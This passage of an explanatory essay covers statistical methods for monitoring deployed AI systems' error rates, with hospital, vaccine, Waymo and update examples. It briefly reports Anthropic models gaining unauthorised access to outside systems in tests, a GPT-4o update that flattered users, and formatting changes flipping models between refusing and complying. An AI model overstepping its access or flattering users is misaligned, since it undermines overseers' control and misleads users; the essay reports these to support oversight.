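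A statement in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into harm to babies at an English hospital, estimates that this chart would have drawn attention to Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. It adds that the signal alone would not have shown that he was a murderer. For an AI model, too, an alarm is a reason to read the failed consultations, and some alarms will have innocent explanations. For example, if a clinic took on the residents of a nursing home, the number of serious errors would probably rise even if the assistant hadn't changed.

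### Fifty kinds of error

A regulator would probably want to know which errors are becoming more common, and might divide them into 50 types, such as missed strokes or wrong advice about drugs. If each type has its own independent test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. To reduce that to about 5%, each test would need a false-alarm chance of one in a thousand.

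Stricter tests are slower, and splitting the data by error type slows them further. If the 5 expected errors a month are spread evenly over 50 types, each type has an expected 0.1 errors a month. Detecting a doubling in one type would then take years, at least 50 times as long as detecting a doubling in the total. Large increases in one type are still easy to see. By chance, two errors of the same type will occur in about a fifth of months, but three will occur in fewer than one month in a hundred.

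Anytime-valid tests can also be combined across types by averaging their e-values. The average is itself a valid e-value, even if the individual e-values depend on one another. Suppose there are 50 types and the alarm sounds when the average reaches 20. One type can trigger it alone with an e-value of 1,000, which is the same threshold the ordinary correction would set. Ten types with e-values of 100 each can also trigger it, so the regulator can detect a general decline that no single test would have shown.

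England's health regulator faced this problem on a much larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that could run about 200,000 CUSUM charts at once, covering some 1,200 patient groups at 160 hospital organisations. Such a system would have been nearly useless if it had to avoid every false alarm. The regulator instead tried to limit the share of alarms that were false, known as the false discovery rate. Keeping this rate below 10% generally required a p-value of about 0.001, which the regulator adopted as a fixed limit.

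Between August 2007 and July 2008 the programme handled 85 alerts. Staff first checked for errors in the records and for unusual patients, then took up 42 alerts with the hospitals. One organisation, Mid Staffordshire, had been triggering alerts since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed its data coding. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths and serious organisational failures. The alerts had pointed to a problem months before the regulator stopped accepting the hospital's explanation.

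### Proving a rate before release

All these tests start from a predicted rate, and a developer needs evidence for that prediction before deployment. Suppose the developer tests the triage assistant on n consultations and finds no serious errors. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding none would be about e⁻ⁿᵖ. This chance falls to 5% when np is 3, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To support a predicted rate of 2 per 100,000, the developer has to test the assistant on 150,000 consultations with no serious errors.

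One error raises the requirement to about 237,000 consultations, and two raise it to about 315,000. An assistant that only just meets the standard, with a true error rate of exactly 2 per 100,000, would get through 150,000 consultations without an error only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its error rate would have to be nearly thirty times lower. Each consultation also needs a reliable correct answer to compare against, which in medicine usually takes a doctor's time.

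Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using such evidence to certify AI systems. They note that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to manage risk without giving a number for acceptable risk. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the system has to meet it. They regard this as a decision about values, like setting a speed limit, which engineers shouldn't make alone. In the second stage, a statistical test calculates an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if that limit is no higher than the probability the authority set.

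The test, which doesn't require access to the model's weights, starts with inputs that the model classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered versions of each, for instance by adding glare to a photograph. For each version, it records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be made to with a standard transformation, the test can estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, including errors too rare to appear in the sample. It then averages the results over all the inputs and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can be from the true one.

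The method depends heavily on the normality assumption, which Levy and Perl acknowledge often fails for language models when the alterations are typing errors. In one such test, the method still came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but it equals 170 errors per 100,000, or 85 times the triage assistant's predicted rate. For small networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, the deviation was below 1%. Neither result shows that the method can estimate very rare failures.

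The paper's main example is a car's automatic emergency braking system, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, borrowed from aviation. The paper divides this risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weights each by how often the car would meet it. The example explains the procedure but gives no measured failure rate or number of test images. It also doesn't explain how to convert a failure rate per image into one per hour.

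The safety margin makes the example impractical. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples to reduce the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence, which would take some 73,000 years at a million images a second. Even the triage assistant's rate of 2 per 100,000 would require 3.7 billion consultations at 95% confidence, compared with 150,000 under the rule of three. Levy and Perl call the inequality conservative, but that understates the problem for rare failures. A method designed for rare events would need far fewer samples, though a one-in-a-billion limit would still require 4.6 billion without a failure.

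The test also leaves out some failures because it starts with images that the model already classifies correctly. It measures how often a disturbance turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it doesn't count a pedestrian whom the system misses in perfect conditions. The proposal's first stage is more useful than its second. If an authority published an acceptable failure rate, monitoring results could be compared with that fixed number, whatever method the developer had used before release.

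### Does the predicted rate hold in use?

Vaccine trials show that careful testing before release can miss rare harms. The two main trials of the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 enrolled more than 43,500 and 30,000 people. According to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*, they were too small to detect myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 vaccinated people. By the rule of three, even if all 43,500 people in the larger trial had received the vaccine and none had developed myocarditis, the result would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 14,500.

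*The Safety of mRNA-1273, BNT162b2 and JNJ-78436735 COVID-19 Vaccines* lists problems with trials other than their size: short follow-up, strict entry rules and participants who differ from the people who later receive the vaccine. An AI developer's test cases can differ from real use in the same way. Suppose the assistant makes 1 serious error per 100,000 consultations with younger patients and 6 per 100,000 with older ones. If a fifth of the test cases involve older patients, the developer will measure 2 errors per 100,000. If two fifths of the clinics' patients are older, the true rate will be 3 per 100,000. Errors would then reach the limit of 10 in 22% of months, although the model performs as well with each age group as it did in the tests.

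Risk adjustment corrects for this by calculating the expected number of errors from the patients who actually come, but its accuracy depends on the available data. In the Imperial College study, death rates still varied more than thirtyfold between doctors after adjustment for age. For models that predict which borrowers will default, *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) instead takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests whether the model still ranks the borrowers correctly, so a recession alone doesn't set off an alarm. An equivalent test for the triage assistant would miss a doubling in errors that affected all patients equally, which is what the regulator wants to detect.

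Small differences in wording can change what a language model does. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases. A test set written by doctors may therefore give a poor estimate of how the assistant responds when patients describe symptoms in their own words.

The prediction may also be wrong by chance. If the developer tested 500,000 consultations and found 10 serious errors, its best estimate is 2 per 100,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 3.7. An English hospital organisation, Taunton and Somerset, had this problem with its targets for reducing a drug-resistant infection, according to a paper on healthcare regulation by Spiegelhalter and colleagues. It had 37 cases in one year and an unusually low 23 in the next, which became its baseline. It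 then had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the following three years and missed its target each time. A developer that runs several tests and advertises the best result would have the same problem, because the advertised error rate would probably be lower than the true one.

A limited release can replace part of the prediction with evidence from real patients, but this is also slow because errors are rare. If 20 of the 400 clinics tried the assistant first, they would together hold 12,500 consultations a month. They would need a year without a serious error to support the developer's figure.

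## What can a few failures show when they share a cause?

The false-alarm rates for the triage assistant are based on the assumption that one serious error does not make another more likely. Suppose instead that each cause produces four serious errors in the same month and then disappears, perhaps because the developer corrects it. The predicted 5 errors a month would then come from an average of 1.25 causes a month.

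Each cause produces 4 errors, so a month needs at least three causes to reach the regulator's limit of 10. This happens in 13% of months, compared with 3.2% when errors are independent. Over a year of monthly checks, an assistant as good as predicted would have an 82% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the monthly risk below 5%, the regulator would have to act only at 16 errors, or four causes. But if the average number of causes doubled, the assistant would reach that higher limit in only 24% of months.

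Clustering also makes a month without errors less informative. If the errors were independent, such a month would occur about once in 12 years. With clusters of four, 29% of months have no errors.

The same number of patients are harmed whether or not the errors share a cause, and a regulator may reasonably act on 12 injuries in either case. But if those injuries came from three unlucky events, they are much weaker evidence about the long-run error rate than if they came from 12 separate ones.

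### How much a cluster is worth

The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, which Leslie Kish proposed for surveys in 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the observations were independent. For clusters of m observations it equals

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

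In the triage example, consultations go wrong in groups of four, so m = 4, ρ = 1 and the design effect is 4. A month's 250,000 consultations therefore carry as much information as 62,500 independent ones, which doubles the margin of error. To support its predicted rate before release, the developer would need 600,000 consultations without a serious error instead of 150,000.

Even a weak correlation matters if the clusters are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of safety tests that contain many variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the test provides only as much information as an independent sample 29% of its size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the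 same prompt. With about 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 outputs provided as much information as 407 independent ones.

This is why a million uses of one version may contain very few tests of an unusual situation. Suppose one patient in 50,000 takes a certain blood thinner and has a complaint that the drug makes urgent. A million consultations include about 20 such patients. If the assistant's results for them have a correlation ρ of 0.8, as Chen found for repeated answers to one question, the 20 consultations provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. More patients would hardly help, because the effective sample size of a single cluster cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25 here. Real patients differ more than repeated questions do, so the correlation is probably lower, but even at 0.3 the limit is 3.3.

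That limit applies to what the 20 patients reveal about unusual situations in general, but they may still show very clearly how the assistant handles this drug. Kaur uses Anthropic's published account of Claude 2, an older model, to show how easily reports confuse the two. In that account, 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many were harmful. The figures therefore give a failure rate for prompts but not for the individual responses that users receive.

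Kaur calls the effective sample size a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the probability of failure vary from one cluster to another. Using the average cluster size for m in the formula, a common shortcut, greatly understates the design effect when cluster sizes are very unequal. If nine causes in ten produce one error each and the tenth produces 31, the average is 4, but the design effect is about 24.

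*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates the margin of error directly from how scores vary together within each cluster, without assuming a value for ρ. This method needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, cites a usual minimum of about 50 and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. The triage assistant would have about 15 clusters in a year, one for each cause.

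### A long record without failures

When tests are correlated, even a very long record without failures can be almost no evidence of reliability. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the example of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. One part of the system had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. If tests are independent, about 46,000 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that this part meets its target.

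Salako and Zhao use a model with two numbers: x, the chance that any one test fails, and λ, the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, the software either passes every test or fails every test, so the chance of a perfect record is 1 − x for any number of tests. Software that only just misses the target would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

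They next imagine an assessor who mostly believes the tests are independent but gives a 5% chance to positive correlation, and they calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long perfect record is easier to explain if all the tests were easy, or if whoever checked the answers missed the failures, than by ordinary good reliability.

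That fall is a worst case, because the calculation assigns the whole 5% to unreliable software and to the most extreme correlation, in which the tests all pass or all fail. An assessor who can see that the tests included hard cases can be less pessimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a companion paper, reports that assuming independence sometimes makes little or no difference. It also finds that an assessor can have less confidence in a system with no failures than in one with some. A plausible reason is that a failure followed by successes rules out the most extreme correlation.

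### One error in 600 consultations

A clinic with one serious error in 600 consultations has a raw rate of 167 per 100,000, or 83 times the predicted rate. But a clinic of this size can't have a rate between zero and 167. If errors are independent, about five of the 400 clinics will look disastrous each month and the rest will look perfect. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) reanalysed death rates at 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had named the best and the worst. The pattern fitted the statistical rule that results vary more in small units than in large ones.

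Shrinkage deals with this by combining each clinic's record with what is known about clinics in general. A gamma distribution is convenient for expressing that prior knowledge because it acts like extra data. Suppose the prior is equivalent to 2 failures in 100,000 consultations. Adding the clinic's own 1 failure in 600 consultations gives 3 failures in 100,600, or about 3 per 100,000.

The result depends on the weight of the prior, which should reflect how much clinics' true failure rates differ. This prior implies that those rates typically lie within about 1.4 per 100,000 of the average. A weaker prior, worth 0.2 failures in 10,000 consultations, would allow larger differences and put the clinic's estimated rate at 11 per 100,000. As the clinic gathers more data, its own record counts for more. *Quantifying Geographic Variation in Health Care Outcomes in the United States* applied the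 same principle to hospitals, giving a hospital's own rate more weight when it could be measured more reliably.

Pooling failure data makes more sense across copies of one model than across hospitals, which employ different surgeons. Failure rates at clinics that run the same weights can differ only because of chance or local conditions.

But averaging can hide a serious problem at one clinic. If the clinic had two errors in those 600 consultations, its estimate would rise only to 4 per 100,000. Yet if errors are independent, at least one of the 400 clinics should have two errors in the same month in only about 3% of months. The estimate stays low because this prior assigns almost no probability to a very high rate at one clinic.

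A better prior would allow for the occasional faulty installation. Suppose one clinic in 1,000 has a faulty drug database that causes 300 serious errors per 100,000 consultations, while the others fail at the predicted rate. If a clinic has one serious error in 600 consultations, the chance that its database is faulty is about 2.5%. If it has two in the same number of consultations, the chance is 79%, and someone should inspect the database.

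Shrinkage can also hide a problem that affects a whole group. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, publishes death rates after heart attacks on its Hospital Compare website. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) studied 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals. The website's model pulled small hospitals' estimated death rates towards the national average because each hospital had little data. But small hospitals as a group had clearly higher death rates, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. George and colleagues recommend pulling each hospital's estimate towards those of similar-sized hospitals, and using information such as nurse staffing.

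They also propose a check that would work for AI models. An estimate for one small clinic is hard to test, but the estimates for many similar clinics should add up to the right total. Suppose 50 clinics don't let the assistant look up medical records, and in a year they have 20 serious errors in 360,000 consultations. With the stronger prior, their individual estimates would imply a total of only 8. The regulator should then estimate error rates for those 50 clinics separately from the rest.

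### Missing reports and missing exposure

Statistical adjustments can't recover failures that nobody reports. If clinics report one serious error in four, an assistant with the predicted error rate leads to an average of 1.25 reports a month, and one with double that rate leads to 2.5. A limit of 10 reports would almost never detect the doubled rate.

Under-reporting also conceals shared causes. If each cause injures four patients and each injury has a one-in-four chance of reaching the regulator, 32% of causes would produce no reports and 42% would produce only one. The regulator would see two or more related reports for only about a quarter of the causes.

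American records on medical AI are incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. None included the event's location, and 32% lacked its date. Two reports concerned deaths, but the reporter did not link the death to the device in either case.

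Most of the reports concerned a few products. Babic and colleagues attribute over 98% of them to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in their breakdown account for only 82%. The database doesn't show how often people used each device, so a large number of reports may reflect heavy use or diligent reporting by the manufacturer rather than a bad product.

Drug regulators have worked with missing exposure for decades. *Signal detection on spontaneous reports of adverse events following immunisation* explains that the most common methods look only at the reports, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people took the drug. They ask whether one type of event makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. The expected number of reports for a pair of product and event is

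(reports on the product × reports of the event) / all reports

Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports on medical assistants, of which 500 concern the triage assistant and 200 concern wrong drug advice. If the two were unrelated, 10 reports would concern both. If there are 30, the ratio of observed to expected is 3.

Small numbers make this ratio unstable too. If a little-used product has 5 reports and a rare error has 20, the expected number for the pair is 0.01, and a single report gives a ratio of 100. Pairs with so few reports are common. The vaccine maker GSK's database held 147,015 reports for 28,425 vaccine-event pairs, or about five per pair.

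For this reason, the World Health Organization's monitoring centre and the FDA both use shrinkage, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. A simple form of shrinkage, which adds two reports to both the observed and expected counts, would reduce the ratio of 100 to about 1.5. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* describes another method, which simulates what the largest score would be if no event were linked to the drug. An event counts as a signal only if its real score is higher than chance would normally produce.

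These methods could miss many of the AI failures that matter. If all the assistant's errors double, each type keeps the same share and the ratios barely change. A flaw in a widely used model can also go unnoticed if the database lists reports by product. If most of the listed products run on that model and the flaw makes them all give wrong drug advice, the expected number of reports rises along with the observed number, and no product stands out. To reveal such a flaw, the reports would have to name the underlying model and its version.

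Better databases may solve part of the problem. The FDA has begun to merge its separate reporting systems into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which launched in March 2026 for drugs, vaccines and some other products, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. The FDA's page lists devices among the products the system will cover. Relevant cases may still be hard to find, because the naming system for medical devices has no codes specific to AI and researchers had to pick out reports by hand, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

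A merged database still doesn't include the number of uses. AI developers can count uses much more easily than drug companies can, because every request goes through the developers' servers. A regulator who obtained those counts, broken down by version and type of use, would not have to estimate risk from reports alone.

### Replaying a failure

Besides counting failures, an investigator can learn from one by rerunning the failed consultation on any copy of the same model version.

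Kaur distinguishes this evidence from evidence about a rate. A month with one serious error when 5 are expected counts in the assistant's favour, because that result is 74 times as probable at the predicted rate as at double that rate. But the same error may expose a flaw. If only one in 50 models without the flaw would appear to reproduce the failure, reproducing it multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by 50. A clean record is almost no evidence against a flaw that affects very few patients, since those patients may not have turned up.

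A reproducible failure doesn't by itself show that the assistant is worse than predicted, because the prediction of 2 serious errors per 100,000 already allows for some flaws. To judge the rate, the investigator needs to know how many patients the flaw affects. If the assistant always fails the one patient in 50,000 for whom the blood thinner makes the complaint urgent, that flaw alone causes 2 errors per 100,000, which is the entire predicted rate. The developer could work out how many patients are affected on the day of the first failure, by replaying the case and searching its records for similar patients, without waiting for more people to be harmed.

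Anthropic used both methods in 2026 after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew of. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of those four. Anthropic also restarted models from chosen points in the records. In one incident the model had recognised a real company and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky. When Anthropic changed identifying details to make the company look fictitious, the model never stopped, which suggests those details mattered.

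Replaying a failure requires good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep logs of what the system did, documentation of the system itself, and information about the tools it used. One example in the paper is a customer-service agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests keeps it from retrieving a customer's order history. An investigator who replayed the conversation with the order history available would see a good answer and might wrongly conclude that nothing had failed.

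The clinic would have to keep the triage assistant's whole conversation and anything it retrieved from the medical records. The developer would have to preserve that version of the assistant in full, because a test on its successor might miss the flaw. The clinic's logs would contain private medical information, so investigators would need controlled access. Public incident databases usually lack such details. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim, which would give companies a reason to keep the evidence.

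Even with complete records, the model may answer the same request differently the second time. Some of the variation comes from choosing words at random, which the developer can repeat if it saved the random generator's starting number. Some also comes from the servers, which process several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch's size can slightly alter the calculations, so an answer may change even when the model always picks the most probable word.

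Engineers can remove this effect, but doing so reduces the system's throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a small model gave identical outputs 1,000 times in a row, with throughput reduced by about 61.5%. A developer could guarantee an exact replay of a past failure only if it was already running the system this way when the failure happened, and few developers would give up more than half their capacity for that guarantee.

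But investigators rarely need an exact copy of the original answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much the calculations vary between runs and found that the variation had a negligible effect on words whose probability was close to 0 or 1, but a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that almost always misreads a drug name should therefore misread it again on nearly any server, while a borderline decision may change. Long answers are harder to reproduce, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) connects this to the greater variation in models that write out their reasoning.

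The useful result is the share of replays that fail. This share should exclude the original failure, because investigators chose the case for having failed. If the true failure rate is 3%, there is a 54% chance that 20 replays will all succeed, so an investigator who stops there may wrongly dismiss the complaint. With 100 replays, that chance falls to 5%.

If the assistant has a tiny chance of error in every consultation, replaying one of its failures will almost always produce a correct answer, and there may be no particular mishandled drug name or symptom to correct. A rise in this kind of error can be detected only by counting failures.

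## Does an update restart the count?

Counting serious errors takes months, and a developer can change the model many times while the regulator waits. Suppose the developer updates the triage assistant every week. Each version then handles about 62,500 consultations, in which the developer predicts an average of 1.25 serious errors. If the regulator judges each version only on its own week and acts at four errors, a version that meets the prediction has a 4% chance of causing a false alarm. But a version with double the predicted error rate has only a 24% chance of reaching four errors. If it doesn't, the next version replaces it before the regulator has a reason to act, and the count restarts at zero.

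If a flaw passes from one version to the next, the regulator has another chance to detect it each week. Over four weeks, an assistant with double the predicted failure rate has a 67% chance of setting off at least one alarm, but an assistant as good as predicted also has a 14% chance. A single count over the same four weeks, with a limit of nine, would catch the doubled rate just as often with half the false alarms.

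Treating all the versions as one model causes the opposite problem. Say the assistant has made 50 serious errors in 40 weeks, exactly as predicted, when an update doubles its error rate. A week later the total will be 52.5 on average, about 2% more than the 51.25 predicted at the old rate. It takes about 12 weeks for the total to reach a level that the old rate would produce by chance less than 5% of the time. By then the update has caused about 15 extra serious errors.

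### Carrying evidence across versions

A change-point test looks for the date on which the error rate changed. The regulator calculates Wald's score for the last week, the last two weeks, the last three and so on, then uses the highest. The CUSUM chart does the same thing more simply, by resetting its score to zero. With weekly data, each error adds 0.69 to the score and each week subtracts 1.25. If the assistant makes three errors in each of four consecutive weeks, the score reaches 3.32, which is above the alarm level of 2.77, although every version stayed below its own limit of four. If the same 12 errors were added to those from the 40 good weeks, the total would be 62 when 55 were expected, and chance alone produces a total that high about one time in five.

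The test works without the dates of the updates, which is useful because some changes, like the routing errors at Anthropic, come without a new version number. The start date with the highest score also indicates which update probably caused the problem, though with so few errors it can easily be several weeks off. The developer can narrow this down by replaying the failure on a version from the middle of the suspect range, discarding half the range and repeating. If there are 16 suspect versions and the flaw has persisted since it first appeared, four rounds will identify the version that introduced it, provided the developer has kept all 16.

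Another method gives older weeks less weight. If each week counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the whole record weighs as much as ten full weeks, with 12.5 expected errors. A doubled error rate then takes about four weeks to stand out, compared with 12 when all weeks count equally. The disadvantage is that even years of good results count for no more than ten weeks.

Ideally, the discount would depend on how much the update changed. A developer could run both versions on old consultations and count how often their recommendations differ, after allowing for how much each version varies when it answers the same case twice. But close agreement doesn't rule out a large increase in rare errors. If the versions agree on 98% of cases, the other 2% could still contain 2,000 serious errors per 100,000 consultations, which is 1,000 times the predicted rate.

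Doctors therefore have to review the cases on which the two versions differ. If the developer replays 150,000 consultations and 2% of the recommendations change, that is 3,000 cases. If the doctors find no serious error among the new recommendations, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the update added fewer than 2 serious errors per 100,000 consultations. This takes much less work than reviewing all 150,000, but it can't rule out an update that nearly doubled the predicted rate. Replays also miss some effects. If the new version asks a patient a different question, the old record doesn't contain the patient's answer.

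A developer could instead give the new version to half of the clinics and leave the others on the old one. If the two versions were equally good and 12 serious errors occurred, the new version would make 10 or more of them only about 2% of the time. This comparison doesn't depend on the predicted rate, and it remains fair if clinics everywhere get better at reporting. But it would take about seven months to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, and during that time half of the clinics would go without any fixes in the new version.

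The regulator can also keep a separate count for each type of failure and carry it across versions. An update that corrects drug names gives the regulator no reason to discard the count of missed strokes, but it does change how many drug errors the regulator should expect. Suppose a misread drug name caused one serious error a month on average, and a successful repair would reduce that to one every 50 months. At least one such error in the first month after the repair would then be about 32 times as likely if the repair did nothing as if it worked. Three months without an error would be weaker evidence that the repair worked, because there is a 5% chance of that even if it did nothing.

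The developer doesn't have to wait for a failure to recur if it keeps a library of past failures and reruns them on every new version. If the model failed the blood-thinner case in 97 of 100 replays before the repair and in 2 of 100 afterwards, the repair has worked for that case. It may not work for similar cases, especially if the developer trained the model on the library. An outside tester should therefore vary the cases and keep some of them secret.

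### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Testing against a library of old failures can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought to include. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 gives an example. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter its users by weakening another signal that had kept flattery in check. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery. The company later committed to blocking a launch over such behaviour even if its other measurements looked good.

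OpenAI withdrew the update and returned its users to a version that already had a record. In such a case, a regulator can resume the older version's count where it stopped. The withdrawn version's failures should stay on file as evidence of how well the developer tests its updates.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo updated its cars to keep them out of freeway construction zones, but more of them later drove into closed lanes. Waymo reported the first incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April one car drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did so. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove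 between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

On 8 June Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It estimated that 100% of them had the defect, although the 13 entries involved at most 13 cars. There may have been more entries, since Waymo also mentioned "other events" and ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) gives the number as "at least 13".

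The incidents had more than one cause. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, according to Waymo, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. When Waymo first reported the recall to NHTSA on 17 June, it described the remedy only in general terms. Its amended report of 2 July said that new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff give more help to cars that had entered one.

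Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car that could drive itself had the update.

Citing documents for the November recall, Rivers reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software again, this time to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered coned-off lanes.

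Sources disagree on that last date. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the entry of three cars into a construction closure on Route 101 to 5 November, the day before the new update. If these are the same three cars and that date is right, the incident is not evidence of whether the update worked. The later date is more likely, because the recall documents give it and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts the Route 101 incident in the previous week.

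On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department cited the Route 101 entries and a car that had apparently tried to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. According to KQED, it noted that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the 18 May entries. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

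Waymo filed its two November recalls on the 19th. According to Claims Journal, the 6 November update had already addressed the one about police hand signals. The closed-lane recall (26E086) had no final remedy when Rivers described it on 30 November, and Waymo was keeping all 4,488 cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

The public evidence doesn't establish whether the spring and autumn incidents had the same cause. Wilkins quotes a description of the later defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, attributing it to the California department but linking to the recall filing. Poor recognition was also one of the faults the June update was supposed to correct. But the June recall covered only fifth-generation cars, while the November recall includes sixth-generation cars, and Waymo attributes the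 later events to unusual circumstances.

Waymo could test this by running its current software on the sensor recordings from May. If the simulated cars still drove between the cones, either the June repair had failed or a later update had undone it. If they avoided the May zones but entered the October zones, the repair was too narrow or the cars had a separate fault.

Waymo's cars made 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and had 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts suggest little improvement per day, but the rate per freeway mile may have fallen considerably, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The incidents also came in clusters, with 12 of the 13 spring entries on two days, and cars that meet the same badly marked closure on the same night provide little more information than one car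 would.

California concluded that the problem had returned without having a precise rate. It treated the incidents as one type of failure across several versions of the software, and the repair in between made the later incidents look worse. This seems right, because construction workers face the same danger from a car entering their lane, whichever code caused it.

NHTSA is taking a similar approach to Waymo's failures around school buses. Some cars that had stopped for a bus set off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted that December, states that all the affected cars already had the corrected software. But most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In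 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is separately examining incidents in Austin, Texas, including two from January.

A regulator can therefore count unsuccessful repairs as well as failures. Twice within about a year, Waymo's cars repeated a type of failure after an update meant to stop it. Successful repairs get less attention, so two examples can't show how often Waymo's repairs fail. But they are a good reason to demand stronger evidence before the cars return to freeways again.

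### When does an update create a new product?

Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. This suited goods that the manufacturer no longer controlled once they were sold. The new Directive keeps a version of this defence, but not for defects caused by software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, if these were within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, so the developer of the triage assistant would remain responsible for every weekly version. It could also be liable for leaving a known error in place, although the Directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to issue updates.

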